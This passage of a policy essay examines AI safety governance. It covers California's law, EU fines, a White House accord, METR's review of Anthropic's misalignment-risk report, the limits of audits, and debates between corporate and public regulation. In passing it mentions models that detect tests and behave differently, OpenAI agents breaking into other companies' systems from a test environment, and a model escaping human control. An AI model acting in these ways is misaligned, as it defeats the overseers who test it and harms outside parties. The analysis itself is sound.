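California's law lets companies decide much of what their safety commitments say. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause one, but it chooses its own thresholds. The law makes it harder for a company to quietly break a published promise, but does little to stop it from publishing a weaker one. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team may not qualify.

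Neither fine would deter a company that expected to gain $50 billion from an early release. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, and 3 per cent of that is $2 billion. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is a bigger threat, because it could cost a developer its European sales.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's text acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to set common standards, which could ease the race between them if they agreed on demanding ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are not among the six signatory companies.

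In early December, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire one on 31 December, wait a year for the report and still meet its commitment.

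The board committees will also depend on who elects the board. At Meta and SpaceX the founder controls that vote, so if a committee opposed him, he could vote its members off the board at the next election.

### What an outside auditor can establish

METR, which evaluates AI models, gave a preview of such audits in October 2026. Anthropic had published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR reviewed that part of the report, and its best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. It relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

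This difference matters because the models keep improving. A company that is safe because its safeguards work may still be safe next year, but one that is safe because its models are too weak to do much damage loses some of that protection with each improvement. An outsider with no stake in the company's argument could point this out even while agreeing with its conclusion.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. Outside review can therefore catch a company presenting its safeguards too favourably, if the reviewer sees the unfavourable evidence.

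But METR could not establish that the models were well aligned. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank statements, but there is no equivalent record of what an AI system would do in a situation it has never encountered.

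To be 95 per cent confident through testing alone that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Even that result means little if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them.

METR had no power to delay a model, and its review appeared about three months after the date that Anthropic's assessment covered, which is a long time in AI development. The auditors under the accord may also have a conflict of interest, because the companies choose and presumably pay them. Enron's outside auditor approved its accounts. A public body could appoint the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that an auditor who reported bad news would not risk losing the client.

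### Whether public rules should replace company governance

A public rule can require caution from everyone at once. In the two-team race described by Armstrong and colleagues, each team cuts its safety level to 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. If a law required a safety level of 0.8, each team would still win half the races, but the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, so both should welcome a rule that neither would adopt alone. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking governments to prepare for roughly this kind of rule.

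A licence would be the most direct form of such a rule. If developers needed a regulator's approval to sell a model, as drug companies do for a new medicine, they would gain nothing by skipping the tests. But some dangers arise before a model is sold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems from inside a test environment, so a licence might also have to cover training. Neither California nor the EU requires a licence.

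Tallarita wants legal controls of this strength. Strine reaches a similar view from the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. The companies that made these products often paid out profits that shareholders kept, and they never fully compensated the people they had harmed. Strine compares business to a football match with a weak referee, where even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. *Amoral Drift* likewise concludes that people who believe AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

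Gadinis objects that this view leaves out how much corporate law already regulates AI. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, he argues that companies make the most consequential decisions about training, testing and release, and that corporate law limits those decisions. The company's legal form determines who has authority over safety. Securities law requires honesty with investors. Directors' duty of oversight requires them to maintain a system for monitoring the risks most central to the business. A Delaware court strengthened that duty in 2019, in a case about an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people.

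Lawsuits over ordinary harms can strengthen the duty of oversight. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Gadinis reasons that after such a verdict, a board can no longer treat its users' safety as a minor matter. In a pending case, OpenAI is accused of overriding its safety team's request for more testing time so it could launch before a competitor. If a court accepted that such an override was a warning sign, other boards would have a legal reason to ask about similar requests.

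This mechanism depends on earlier harm that a jury can see, so it works poorly for a danger that might first appear as a catastrophe. Another limit is that the duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention but does not specify what they should decide. Gadinis accepts that a company can meet all its duties and still have no direction on what to do.

He looks to companies' own rules for that direction. Microsoft created a committee to write principles for AI, then an office to apply them, and he thinks the EU's AI Act largely copies that structure. If so, regulators need company governance as a source of tested ideas, and replacing either with the other makes little sense. But a company that writes the first version of the rules can leave out whatever would cost it most, which may be why California lets developers choose their own thresholds.

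Gadinis also gives an example of company rules failing. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose owner seemed to be planning gun violence. The safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders only closed the account, because the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The owner later carried out a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and Canada has since introduced a bill under which such reports might become compulsory.

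Governments may do no better, and they are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not fine makers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. A company can change its safety policy in an afternoon, which helps it respond to new dangers but also makes its promises easy to drop.

The companies also lobby the governments that are supposed to restrain them. Strine warns that corporations can spend other people's money on politics, and would require a large majority of shareholders to approve such spending. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter AI bill that included yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The following year, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100 million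 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger rules. The profit motive can thus influence safety laws as well as companies' own decisions, but voters and companies with different interests can influence those laws too.

Governments compete much as companies do. A country that slows its AI developers may fear losing jobs, tax revenue or a military advantage to one that does not. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, partly to keep American companies ahead. Strine worries that small jurisdictions will attract AI companies by shielding them from liability, as tax havens have attracted profits. He also thinks the rivalry between democratic and authoritarian states makes it impossible to stop AI from accelerating.

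Strine hopes that the EU's rules will encourage other countries to adopt similar ones, because the EU is a large market and any developer that wants customers there has to comply, wherever it is based. But a developer can choose not to launch a model in Europe, and that model could still harm Europeans if it escaped human control.
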